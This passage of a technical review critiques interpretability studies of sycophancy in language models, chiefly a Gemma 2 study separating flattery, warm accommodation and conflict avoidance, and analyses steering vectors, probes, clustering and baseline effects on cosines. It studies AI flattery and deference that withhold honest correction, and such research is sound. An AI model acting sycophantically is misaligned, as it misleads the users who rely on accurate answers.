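Some evidence suggests that the spread affects how reliably the average vector steers a model. Braun computed steering vectors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The average vector steered the model more reliably on datasets where the individual activation differences pointed in more similar directions. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where a single direction poorly approximates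 how the model represents the behaviour. The result is a correlation across datasets, so it doesn't establish that reducing the spread would improve steering.

### Matching when the pairs are not exact

Exact pairs require a scene that makes sense under every condition, and sometimes none exists. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) compared answers to biomedical questions with answers to general instructions, but no biomedical question has an exact general counterpart. They collected an activation for every token of both sets of answers. For each biomedical activation, they found the general activation in the same batch with the smallest cosine distance and subtracted it. They reasoned that an activation carries information about both its token and the context, so pairing similar activations should make the contextual difference stand out.

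The search may pick the same general activation many times. It runs in batches to stop a few activations from dominating the pairs, but reuse within a batch is unlimited. With reuse, the mean of the matched differences no longer equals the difference in means, which can be an advantage. Suppose the positive activations are (10, 2, 1) and (10, 1, 1) and the negative ones are (10, 2, 0) and (10, −2, 0). The two sets cover different situations, which contributes the 1.5 in the difference in means, (0, 1.5, 1). Both positive activations have (10, 2, 0) as their nearest neighbour, so the matched differences are (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1), with a mean of (0, −0.5, 1). Matching has changed the contamination from the situation from 1.5 to −0.5, a third of its original size and with the opposite sign.

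Unlike exact pairing, nearest-neighbour matching removes some of the difference the researcher wants to keep. The search compares whole activations, including the part that reflects the behaviour, so among negative examples equally close in topic, it selects the one whose activation is otherwise most similar to the positive example's. If a few rogue dimensions dominate the cosine similarity, they will determine which examples are matched.

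Researchers who need activations from the model's reply face another problem, because the replies themselves differ between conditions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a strict way to avoid this. The experimenters generated one reply under a neutral system prompt, then ran the model over it twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. They checked that the reply's tokens were identical in both passes and averaged the difference in activations over them. This difference can't come from the reply's wording, but it can still contain an interaction between the system prompt and the reply's topic. For example, the model may process a sentence about medicine differently from a sentence about money when the system prompt describes a reckless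 speaker.

### How additive hidden states are

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split activations into a global mean, an effect of the token's position in the text, an effect of the text and a residual. They applied this to GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2. The position and text effects were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.05 in GPT-2 and 0.19 in Llama 2 on web text. Perpendicular effects can still interact, but this design can't measure whether they do. Each position in each text occurs once, with one particular word, so the residual combines the interaction with everything specific to that word.

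Separating these requires several examples of each pairing. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, got them by training small transformers from scratch on synthetic sequences. In one experiment, each sequence was a series of rolls of one of three loaded dice, and the model had to work out which. In another, one of three Markov chains produced each sequence, so the probabilities for each symbol depended on the previous symbol. A further experiment used linear regression problems. Yan and colleagues averaged the activations for each combination of task and current token, then calculated how much of the variance between these averages was due to interaction. The table shows their figures beside those Houghton and colleagues obtained by the same kind of calculation for words in six pretrained language models.

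| Factors | Source | Interaction share, early layer | Interaction share, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die and last roll | Yan and colleagues | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Regression task and input | Yan and colleagues | under 0.001 | 0.117 |
| Markov chain and last symbol | Yan and colleagues | under 0.001 | 0.512 |
| Word and noun/verb | Houghton and colleagues | under 0.01 | 0.096 to 0.245 |
| Word and subject/object | Houghton and colleagues | under 0.01 | 0.045 to 0.094 |

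Once the die is identified, its last roll doesn't help predict the next one. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends jointly on the chain and the last symbol, so the model must compute something specific to that pairing to predict it. Yan and colleagues interpret their results as support for additivity because the interaction is small in most layers. That is fair for the early and middle layers, but in the last two layers of the Markov model the interaction makes up 42% and 51% of the variance between pairings.

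In the word data, the interaction between word and class can make up much of what remains after a subtraction. In the final layer, the noun/verb class accounted for 4 to 8% of the variance between averages and the interaction for 10 to 25%. Subtracting the average activation of "walk" as a noun from its average as a verb, and doing the same for the other words, cancels the word effect. The interaction then accounts for 55 to 86% of the average squared length of these differences, compared with 31 to 65% for subject and object. Houghton and colleagues estimated each part from two separate halves of the data, so chance variation between examples shouldn't inflate these numbers.

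They also measured the direction of the interaction. For nouns and verbs, 11 to 24% of it lay in the directions spanned by the word and class effects, compared with at most 6% for random directions. Most of the interaction in these models therefore lies outside those directions. In the worked example above, all of it lay along the axis that separates the situations, where a researcher could easily spot it. In these models, checking a deviation vector for overlap with known situation directions would miss most of the leak.

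Sometimes the interaction is the answer itself. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences stating that the gap between two dates equals the gap between a third date and a fourth, and the model had to supply the fourth. If the first three dates are in January, March and May, the answer is July. The researchers ran every combination of months for the three given dates, with ten variations of the names, nouns and days. Knowing only one of the months doesn't narrow down the answer, so the answer can't be in the additive parts of the activation and has to be in an interaction.

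In the middle layers, the interaction between A and B at the last token was arranged by the gap between the two months. From about layer 18, the three-way interaction was arranged by the answer. Arora and colleagues then removed each interaction in turn. Removing the A–B interaction hurt performance most around layers 15 to 17, and removing the three-way interaction hurt it after that. When they kept only the mean and the three-way interaction in the later layers, the correct month was among the model's top three predictions more often than the 85% rate of the unmodified model. Two other pairwise interactions were arranged just as neatly by the gaps between their months, but removing them made hardly any difference. They repeated the experiments on several other models, including the base version of Gemma 2 9B.

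Flattery is surely more like this task than like rolling dice, because what to praise and which worry to leave out depend on the combination of persona and scene. Averaging over situations to get a clean direction may therefore discard the part of the activation that determines what the model writes.

Interactions also appear in the model's outputs. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests whether the log-probability of a correct answer is the sum of a term for the fact and a term for how the task elicits it. The interaction's share of the variance rose from about 0.04 early in training to between 0.21 and 0.23 in the post-trained models. In the final model, it was 0.41 when calculated from plain probabilities instead of log-probabilities. The amount of interaction therefore depends on the scale of measurement, and for activations it likewise depends on whether they are measured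 before or after normalisation.

### Personas and tasks

The closest test for persona prompts comes from Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*. Xu compared four prompts at a time: a neutral persona ("a thoughtful person") with a neutral task, a specific persona with the neutral task, the neutral persona with a specific task, and the specific persona with the specific task. If the persona and the task combine additively, the fourth activation should equal the first plus the separate effects of persona and task. The discrepancy is

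a(task, persona) − a(task, neutral) − a(neutral task, persona) + a(neutral task, neutral)

which is simply the deviation vector for the persona in one task minus its deviation vector in the other. In the altered example it would be (0, 0.8, 1) − (0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.8, 0).

Xu replaced the real activation at the last prompt token with the additive prediction and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed over the next ten tokens. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and Xu treats values below 0.1 as practically no change. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, with eight personas of several sentences each and six tasks, the median was 0.07 at layer 10, 0.23 at layer 14 and 0.52 at layer 18. At layer 14, the cosine between the real combined effect and the additive prediction was 0.82. Two small Qwen models also showed good additivity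 in early and middle layers and less in later ones.

The larger Gemma 2 model in the sycophancy study has 42 layers, and Xu's model has 26. If depth scales proportionally, layer 18, where Jain and colleagues did most of their geometric analysis, corresponds to about layer 11 in the smaller model, near the edge of the range where the additive prediction works. The deepest layers they studied fall well outside that range.

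Even Xu's good results are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. In a follow-up, Xu looked for words typical of each persona, such as "single point of failure" for an engineer, in the first 80 tokens of the reply. They appeared in 16 of 24 replies from the unmodified model, 14 of 24 with the additive prediction at layer 14, and 15 of 24 when Xu subtracted the persona's entire effect from the last prompt token. When the prompt contained no persona, they appeared in only 1 of 24. The model can still attend to the persona text while writing the reply, so the activation at one position hardly matters for this test.

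The same repair could lower the KL divergence in early layers, because later layers can still get information from the prompt. Arora and colleagues controlled for this by replacing the last token's activation with the mean alone, to measure how much the later layers could rebuild. Before layer 17, adding the three-way interaction to the mean was no better than using the mean alone.

Xu also found that the interaction vector could be long relative to the combined effect even where the substitution barely changed the output. One possible reason, which Xu didn't test, is that the next layer's normalisation removes part of the difference. Such an interaction may be harmless when predicting the next few words, but it still has its full effect on the angles between deviation vectors, because those are measured on the raw vectors.

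The same decomposition would work on the activations from the sycophancy study, but that study has only one prompt for each pairing of situation and persona. An interaction could therefore reflect how the persona combines with the social situation, or just how it combines with one wording of that situation. Several paraphrases of each situation, like the ten variations Arora and colleagues used, would separate the two.

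## A worked study: three modes of sycophancy in Gemma 2

The sycophancy study uses only one wording of each persona, so its results depend on the content of a few sentences. Jain and colleagues based those sentences on HEXACO, a model of human personality with six broad traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, each with four narrower facets. Psychologists measure these traits with questionnaires. Flexibility, the willingness to compromise, is a facet of agreeableness.

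### From personality traits to personas

The project's original plan was more ambitious. In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) proposed finding a direction in activation space for each facet, then adding and subtracting these directions to produce sycophancy. One of their five combinations was flexibility plus liveliness minus fairness. They only found directions for the six broad traits and for sycophancy, using 200 contrasting pairs of prompts for each, in four small Llama and Qwen models. The sycophancy direction was most similar to the one for extraversion and had little or no correlation with those for openness, conscientiousness and emotionality. It also correlated with honesty-humility, which they attributed to modesty, although HEXACO associates flattering others with low honesty-humility.

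In the 2026 study, Jain and colleagues set the arithmetic aside and used revised recipes to write the persona prompts:

| Mode | High facets | Low facet | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm accommodation | gentleness, flexibility, dependence | prudence | warm, quiet compliance |
| Flattery | flexibility, liveliness | sincerity | praise and enthusiasm |
| Conflict avoidance | flexibility, anxiety | prudence | hedged, cautious deference |

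They predicted that flattery and conflict avoidance would be furthest apart in activation space, with warm accommodation between them, and that conflict avoidance would be closest to the baseline. They use the facets to help write and name the modes, and don't claim the model has a personality in the human sense.

The prompts make some of these predictions easy to satisfy. Warm accommodation and conflict avoidance share two facets, and their prompts overlap in wording. Both personas adjust their position to "preserve the relationship", and neither puts much effort into careful checking. The warm persona even puts "avoiding conflict above all else", which is supposed to be the other mode's defining motive. A model that only encoded its instructions would also place these two modes close together.

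Researchers don't agree on whether all of this behaviour is sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. The experts reliably recognised open flattery as sycophantic, but not softened feedback or the avoidance of criticism. Conflict avoidance often takes these milder forms, as when Sarah thanks her doctor and keeps her worries to herself.

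### Situations, prompts and recordings

Jain and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write the situations. They crossed eight settings, such as the workplace, the family and healthcare, with eight kinds of pressure, such as authority, flattery and the risk of conflict. This gave 948 situations of two to four sentences, about 15 per combination. In one, a financially dependent sister calls in tears to ask for a loan. In another, a manager presents misleading quarterly results as accurate and asks for a sign-off. They ran each situation under the three modes and the neutral baseline, for a total of 3,792 prompts.

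The baseline persona is honest and respectful while "maintaining your own perspective when you believe it is correct". Its prompt has 30 words, and the mode prompts have between 83 and 94. Each mode prompt describes what the person wants from others, what makes them give way and what they neglect as a result, while the baseline prompt has no such detail. A deviation vector in this study therefore compares a detailed character with a sparsely described one, as well as a sycophantic character with an honest one. A fifth persona, a 71-word portrait of someone who never yields to social pressure, could have helped separate these two contrasts, but the researchers used it only to compare replies and recorded activations only for the other four conditions.

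The study used Gemma-2-9B-it, which Google trained to follow instructions. Jain and colleagues describe the persona as a system turn, but according to Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, these models support only user and model roles, and system instructions belong in the first user message. In that format, every prompt ends with a marker that opens the model's turn, so the last token is part of this marker.

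They trained the probes on 80% of the situations and tested them on the rest, keeping all four versions of each situation in the same set. This split tests whether a probe works in unfamiliar situations, but not whether it works with unfamiliar descriptions of a flatterer, because both sets use the same four persona prompts. The perfect accuracy from layer 14 onwards therefore shows that a linear probe can tell these four prompts apart by their effect on the last token, even in unfamiliar situations.

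### Separation before and after subtraction

Because probes need labels, Jain and colleagues also tried K-means, a clustering method that works without them. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The researchers scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the clusters match the personas exactly and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

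With three clusters for the three modes, K-means scored 1.000 at layers 18 and 22, both "before removal" and "after removal". Jain and colleagues don't define removal, but they probably mean subtracting the situational content. They may not have subtracted the matched baseline in every case, because they also report clustering all four conditions after removal, and subtracting the baseline from itself would turn all 948 baseline activations into zero vectors. Subtracting each situation's average over the four conditions would avoid this.

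On either version of that reading, the subtraction wasn't needed to separate the modes, because k-means recovered the personas without error from activations that still contained everything the situations contributed.

K-means is designed to minimise the variance within clusters. If a few types of scene had produced the largest differences, it would have grouped workplace scenes together and family scenes together, whatever the persona. It grouped them by persona instead, so persona probably accounts for more variance than any three-way grouping of the scenes. The claim that situations account for most of the variance could still be true if their variance is spread across many directions, with little in each. Suppose the personas contribute a variance of 5 in each of two directions and the situations a variance of 1 in each of a hundred others. Situations then account for 91% of the total,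 but K-means would still tend to split the data by persona.

Removal did help two other clustering methods. Spectral clustering links each activation to its nearest neighbours and cuts the resulting network where it has the fewest links. Its score at layer 18 rose from 0.498 to 1.000, plausibly because an activation's neighbours before removal included the same scene under other personas. HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions separated by sparse ones, improved from 0.949 to 1.000 at layer 18 but only from 0.531 to 0.571 at layer 22. Removal therefore makes the modes easier to find for methods that depend on close neighbours, although the activations already contained the information needed to separate them.

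### Angles between the modes

Subtracting the baseline changes the angles between modes much more. Averaging a mode's deviation vectors over all situations gives its deviation centroid. At layer 18, the cosine similarity between centroids was 0.871 (about 29 degrees) for warm accommodation and conflict avoidance, 0.746 (about 42 degrees) for warm accommodation and flattery, and 0.630 (about 51 degrees) for flattery and conflict avoidance. The raw averages were at most about 8 degrees apart.

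The order matches what Jain and colleagues predicted, but it was already present in the raw averages. Subtracting the same average baseline from two modes doesn't change the difference between them, only the point from which the angles are measured. The three modes lie in almost the same direction when measured from a distant origin, but in clearly different directions when measured from the baseline.

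A centroid is only an average, so Jain and colleagues also compared the modes' deviation subspaces, using 50 PCA directions for each. They calculated the principal angles between each pair of subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to the fiftieth. They counted a dimension as shared if the cosine of its angle was above 0.9. Warm accommodation and conflict avoidance shared 17 of 50 dimensions, warm accommodation and flattery shared 13, and flattery and conflict avoidance shared 8. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space would share none, since even their closest directions would have a cosine of about 0.23.

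The best-aligned directions were almost identical in all three modes and accounted for about 40% of the deviation variance. Jain and colleagues interpret them as a common sycophancy axis. In their view, a single steering vector, such as the one Panickssery and colleagues computed, captures this shared axis but misses the directions in which the modes differ.

But anything that the three mode prompts share and the baseline prompt lacks, including their length, will also contribute to a common axis. Length could also explain another of their measurements. An attention head in layer 22, which they call a general sycophancy gate, gave the persona's description a larger share of its attention under every mode than under the baseline, by 0.22 to 0.23. But a mode's description is about three times as long as the baseline's. In a prompt with a 60-word situation, a head that spread its attention evenly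 over all the words would give about 0.18 of it to the baseline description and 0.40 to a mode's, also an increase of 0.22. So the measured increase doesn't show that the head responds to sycophancy, although it may well do so.

### From layer to layer

Jain and colleagues compared the six recorded layers to find where the modes are most distinct. The silhouette score measures how much closer each activation is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The Fisher ratio is the variance between the modes divided by the variance within them. The last three columns of the table use a different method, the logit lens, and give the KL divergence of each mode's predictions from the baseline's.

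| Layer | Silhouette | Fisher ratio | Warm accommodation | Flattery | Conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.138 | 0.420 | | | |
| 18 | 0.365 | 1.643 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| 22 | 0.266 | 1.036 | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.024 |
| 26 | 0.162 | 0.577 | 0.673 | 2.480 | 0.218 |
| 30 | 0.142 | 0.494 | 11.40 | 11.51 | 7.47 |
| 33 | | | 18.64 | 13.68 | 12.86 |
| 34 | 0.140 | 0.471 | | | |
| 40 | | | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

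Every separation measure was highest at layer 18, but the study recorded only every fourth layer, so the true peak could be anywhere between layers 15 and 21. The probes don't help locate it because they are perfect at all six recorded layers.

The Fisher ratio is hard to reconcile with the study's account of its own method, whether it was computed from raw activations or deviation vectors. Taken literally, a ratio of 1.643 means that 62% of the variance at layer 18 is between the modes and 38% is within them. If the researchers used raw activations, the within-mode part includes the whole effect of the situation, so the situation can't account for most of the variance. If they used deviation vectors, the within-mode part consists of interactions between persona and situation, so over a third of the variation remaining after the subtraction still depends on the situation. At layer 34, about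 two thirds of it does.

The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a probability for every possible next token. The modes' predictions were nearly the same as the baseline's up to layer 22, began to diverge at about layer 23 and differed most around layers 32 and 33. Jain and colleagues combine this result with the separation measures and an ablation experiment to propose three stages, in which the model first represents the mode, then uses it and only later commits to an output.

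The early part of that sequence depends on how well the lens works in middle layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the lens assumes an activation is already in the format the output layer expects, which may not be true until late in the network. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) treats the lens's unreliability in early layers as well established. A divergence near zero at layer 18 could therefore mean that the modes don't yet affect the prediction, or that they affect it in a form the lens can't decode.

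The late part has a different problem. At layer 33 the divergence was 18.64 (in natural logarithms), which means that the tokens likely under one persona are, on average, over a hundred million times less likely under the other. By layer 40, one layer before the last, it had fallen back to between 0.05 and 0.11. If the layer 33 difference had reflected the model's eventual output, it should have lasted. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that the lens shows information present at a layer and not the final output, because later layers may overwrite that information. The small final divergence fits the replies in the doctor's-office scene, where the conflict-avoidant and neutral personas both begin by telling the doctor how kind he is. The patient's questions about her treatment come two sentences later, and the study has no activations from that point in the reply.

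### Perfect probes and a 57.8% judge

The study's central claim is that the modes are internally distinct although they produce very similar replies. To measure the similarity, Jain and colleagues gave 5,000 replies to GPT-4o-mini and asked it which of five personas had produced each one. They repeated this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Both models also scored each reply for sycophancy from 0 to 1, and the last column gives GPT-4o-mini's average.

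| Persona | Identified by GPT-4o-mini | Identified by Claude | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-sycophantic | 92.2% | 91.8% | 0.05 |
| Neutral baseline | 57.3% | 43.1% | 0.35 |
| Flattery | 72.0% | 80.4% | 0.94 |
| Warm accommodation | 48.6% | 32.7% | 0.91 |
| Conflict avoidance | 18.7% | 39.3% | 0.87 |
| All five | 57.8% | 57.5% | |

The overall figure of 57.8% mixes the three modes with two personas that aren't sycophantic. For the modes alone, GPT-4o-mini averaged 46%. It mistook conflict avoidance for warm accommodation 51% of the time, and these are the two personas whose prompts overlap. Its detailed scores couldn't have separated the modes well either, because all three were at or near the top of the scale for correction of errors, conflict aversion and yielding to pressure. Only the flattery score distinguished them clearly.

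Comparing these figures with the probes' 100% is unfair because the probes had more information than the judges. Each probe learned from 3,032 labelled activations, while the judges had a description of the task and no training. The probes also read activations that the model computed with the persona prompt in its context, while the judges saw only the reply.

Training can make a large difference to what a classifier finds in text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a passage, with 97.1% accuracy. Shuffling the words of each passage hardly lowered the accuracy, so word choice carried much of the evidence. But when all the passages came from one model with different sampling settings, the classifier did little better than chance. Replies under different personas also come from one model,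 though the instructions behind them differ much more. The judges' scores don't show how well a trained classifier would do on these replies. A fair counterpart to the probe would be a classifier trained on the replies to the 758 or so training situations and tested on the rest.

Another way to make the comparison fair is to give the text classifier the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats a classifier that sees just the prompt text. In the sycophancy study, each persona has a fixed description, so a program could identify every flattering run by searching for the word "savvy", and the probes can't improve on that. A probe can pass this kind of test when the text doesn't reveal the answer. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used probes to catch unsafe items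 that a safety classifier had missed. The probes caught 29–81% of these items, depending on the classifier and dataset, while a control that used only text features caught 7–56%. For the sycophancy study, the relevant evidence is the experiment in which Jain and colleagues left out the persona prompts.

The replies do preserve some of the structure in the activations. When the researchers converted the replies into vectors with a separate text model, warm accommodation and conflict avoidance were again the most similar pair (0.753), and flattery and conflict avoidance were the least similar (0.689).

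At layer 18, the sycophantic activation nearest to a baseline activation was conflict-avoidant in 84.7% of cases, but the sycophantic reply nearest to a baseline reply was most often flattering (54.2%). Jain and colleagues conclude that the model is conflict-avoidant internally and sociable on the surface, and suggest that training on human feedback may have made conflict avoidance its default. They place the baseline "inside" the conflict-avoidant region, but their own clustering contradicts this, because K-means separated the baseline from all three modes without error. A conflict-avoidant activation can be the nearest one and still be far away. The baseline runs also had their own persona prompt, so they don't show how the model behaves by default. Replies in the three modes were about equally similar to the baseline replies, with average cosines of 0.648 for flattery, 0.627 for warm accommodation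 and 0.609 for conflict avoidance.

### One model, and the evidence from others

Jain and colleagues read their results as evidence that sycophancy consists of distinct modes that produce similar outputs, and that a single sycophancy score doesn't distinguish between them. They acknowledge that they studied only one model and haven't used their directions to switch it from one mode to another. They also acknowledge that the modes may be separable because of statistical regularities in the text of the situations. That text is the same for every mode in the main experiment, so the text of the personas is the more obvious worry there.

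Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) had already separated sycophantic agreement from praise without persona prompts. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, they used conversations in which a user asserts, for instance, that 18 − 12 = 5. They varied whether the user's claim was right and whether the reply contained praise, then computed difference-in-means directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the cosine between the two agreement directions was about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Adding any one of the three directions mainly changed the corresponding behaviour, and this also held in a smaller Qwen model and in Llama 3.1 8B. This is good evidence that flattery and false agreement are separate in several models, but it doesn't extend to the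 finer distinction between warm accommodation and conflict avoidance, which are both ways of agreeing.

Whether closely related kinds of sycophancy share a direction can depend on the model. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in to a user's factual error with adopting a user's opinion. They trained a probe on each kind and tested it on the other. They measured transfer by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random sycophantic example above a random non-sycophantic one. In Gemma 3 12B, a newer relative of Gemma 2, the probes transferred well, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.91, and the steering vectors for the two kinds had a cosine of 0.84. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUCs fell to 0.61 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance, and the cosine was −0.11. Baez and colleagues caution that subtle differences between their datasets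 may have affected these numbers. Even so, they used the same procedure on both models and found almost one direction in Gemma and two in Llama. The cosine of 0.871 between warm accommodation and conflict avoidance may also be specific to Gemma 2.

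## What angles and clusters of deviation vectors can and cannot show

The deviation vectors for warm accommodation and conflict avoidance both come from subtracting the same baseline, and that alone makes them similar. Zero is therefore the wrong comparison for their cosine of 0.871, even though unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions have a cosine near zero.

### The similarity a shared baseline creates

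Suppose that each average activation is a common vector plus a part specific to its condition: *x* for flattery, *y* for conflict avoidance and *z* for the neutral baseline. The common vector cancels, so the deviation vectors are *x* − *z* and *y* − *z*. Suppose also that *x*, *y* and *z* are at right angles and have length 1, so the three conditions have nothing in common beyond the common vector. Then

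(x − z) · (y − z) = x·y − x·z − z·y + z·z = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1

With *x* = (1, 0, 0), *y* = (0, 1, 0) and the baseline *z* = (0, 0, 1), the deviation vectors are *x* − *z* = (1, 0, −1) and *y* − *z* = (0, 1, −1). They share the −1 because the same baseline is subtracted from both. This makes their dot product 1, and each has a squared length of 2, so their cosine is 1/2.

More generally, if the parts specific to the modes have length *m* and the part specific to the baseline has length *b*, the cosine is

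b² / (b² + m²)

The cosine is 0.8 when the baseline's part is twice as long as each mode's part and 0.2 when it is half as long. It would be zero only if the baseline's part had zero length.

The right angles aren't essential. Any three conditions that are equally far apart form an equilateral triangle, so whichever one is the baseline, the deviation vectors to the other two are 60 degrees apart. If Jain and colleagues had used a pirate persona as their baseline, the three sycophantic modes would probably have looked even more alike, because all three would have been far from it.

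The same problem arises in single-cell experiments, where biologists switch genes on or off, measure the activity of thousands of genes, and subtract the average of untreated control cells. In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked why models that predict these changes often do worse than a trivial predictor that always gives the average of all treated cells. A common score is the correlation between the predicted and observed changes from the control. If all the treated cells differ from the controls in some shared way, that difference is part of every change, so the trivial predictor scores well.

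In 10,000 simulated datasets, the trivial predictor's score increased with the size of this systematic difference (a correlation of 0.54) and decreased with the number of control cells (−0.48). When there are few control cells, their average is inaccurate, and its error also affects every change measured from it. More control cells reduce this error but not the systematic difference. Mejia and colleagues therefore recommend measuring changes from the average of all treated cells.

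### Measuring from the modes' own average

Researchers can do the same with behaviours. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), for instance, measures each concept from the mean of all the class averages instead of a single neutral class. But this builds in a bias of its own, in the opposite direction. When we subtract the average of K conditions from each of them, the results must add up to zero. If they all have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine *c*, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)*c*. Setting this to zero gives

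c = −1/(K − 1)

If three modes are equally far from one another, the deviation vectors of any two have a cosine of −1/2 when the baseline is the average of the three modes, and +1/2 when the baseline is as far from each mode as the modes are from one another.

Jain and colleagues don't report the cosines around the modes' own average, but these can be estimated from their raw distances, assuming that the three average activations have the same length, L. The squared distance between two of them is then 2L²*d*, where *d* is their published cosine distance. In units where L² is 5,000, the squared distance is 70 between warm accommodation and flattery (*d* = 0.0070), 36 between warm accommodation and conflict avoidance (*d* = 0.0036), and 102 between flattery and conflict avoidance (*d* = 0.0102).

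To get a mode's squared distance from the average of all three, we add its squared distances to the other two, divide by 3, and subtract one ninth of the total (208/9 = 23.1):

- warm accommodation: (70 + 36)/3 − 23.1 = 12.2
- flattery: (70 + 102)/3 − 23.1 = 34.2
- conflict avoidance: (36 + 102)/3 − 23.1 = 22.9

The law of cosines then gives the angles. For warm accommodation and flattery, the cosine is

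(12.2 + 34.2 − 70) / (2 × √(12.2 × 34.2)) = −0.58

| Pair | Cosine from the neutral baseline (published) | Cosine from the modes' average (approximate recalculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm accommodation and flattery | 0.746 | −0.58 |
| Warm accommodation and conflict avoidance | 0.871 | −0.03 |
| Flattery and conflict avoidance | 0.630 | −0.80 |
| Any pair, if all conditions were equidistant | 0.50 | −0.50 |

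The recalculated figures are rough. If two of the averages differed in length by 5%, that would add about 12 to their squared distance.

The pairs keep their order, but their angles change greatly. Warm accommodation and conflict avoidance go from nearly parallel to perpendicular, and flattery and conflict avoidance go from fairly similar to almost opposite. Only the origin has changed, so a statement like "flattery and conflict avoidance mostly point the same way" depends as much on the neutral persona as on the two modes.

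The same goes for the common sycophancy axis. The average of the three mean deviation vectors is the modes' average minus the baseline, and the change of origin removes exactly this difference. Any three conditions have such an axis relative to a fourth, so only its strength could be a finding. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) measures that strength, under the name "systematic variation", as the mean cosine between each shift from the control and the average shift. Four equidistant conditions would give √(2/3), or about 0.82. If the sycophantic modes' deviation vectors are equally long, their published cosines give about 0.91.

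The modes therefore share somewhat more than the arithmetic alone would produce. If we again assume that the deviation vectors have equal length, cosines above 0.5 mean that the modes are closer to one another than to the baseline. So the three sycophantic prompts do differ as a group from the neutral one, though the difference could still be due to prompt length.

### A shared direction in a speech model

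A shared direction can be partly an artefact and still affect the model's behaviour. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) studied Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli averaged its activations separately over angry, happy, sad and surprised recordings, then subtracted the average over neutral recordings from each. After Kuli scaled the four resulting vectors to the same length, a single direction accounted for 61 to 64% of their total squared length.

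Five equidistant conditions (four emotions and a neutral baseline) would give 62.5%, so the total is not evidence that the emotions share anything. The individual cosines do show that anger, happiness and surprise have something in common that sadness lacks. Those three had cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with the shared direction, while sadness had only 0.245. Equidistant conditions would give each emotion a cosine of 0.79.

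Part of it may simply be a departure from neutral speech. Adding any of the four vectors while Moshi spoke lowered a classifier's probability for "neutral" from 0.60 to 0.13 or less, whereas random vectors of the same size left it between 0.53 and 0.60.

When Kuli removed the shared direction completely, the cosine between anger and happiness went from 0.69 to −0.56. This doesn't show that the two are opposites, because the three emotion vectors were about equally aligned with the removed direction. Their remainders therefore had to nearly cancel, with cosines averaging somewhere near −1/2. The anger vector also stopped working for steering, as the classifier's average probability of "angry" fell from 0.18 to 0.02. With only half of the shared direction removed, it rose to 0.29. Steering can evidently depend on a component that the choice of baseline would produce anyway.

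### Principal angles and situation-dependent variation

The cosines above compare averages. The principal angles between the modes' deviation subspaces, which compare how the deviation vectors spread out, take three steps to calculate:

1. For each mode, PCA on the 948 deviation vectors gives 50 perpendicular directions of length 1.
2. The dot products of one mode's directions with the other's form a 50-by-50 table.
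3. A singular value decomposition of this table rotates each set of directions within its own subspace until every direction has one partner in the other set and is perpendicular to the rest. The dot products of the partners are the cosines of the principal angles.

In ordinary space, a floor spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and a ramp spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) are two planes whose spanning vectors are already paired as the principal angles require. The dot products of the pairs are 1 and 0.6, so the principal angles are 0 and 53 degrees. The first angle is 0 because the planes share a line, and the second is the tilt between them.

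Two subspaces overlap more by chance when the space containing them has fewer dimensions. In three dimensions, for example, any two planes through the same point share a line. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces of the full 3,584-dimensional space would have no principal cosines above 0.9, but deviation vectors may occupy far fewer dimensions. If they filled only 100, the principal angles between two random 50-dimensional subspaces within those dimensions would be spread roughly evenly from 0 to 90 degrees, and about 14 of the 50 cosines would exceed 0.9. The study's counts of 17, 13 and 8 are impressive only if the deviation vectors occupy many more than 100 dimensions, and Jain and colleagues don't report that number.

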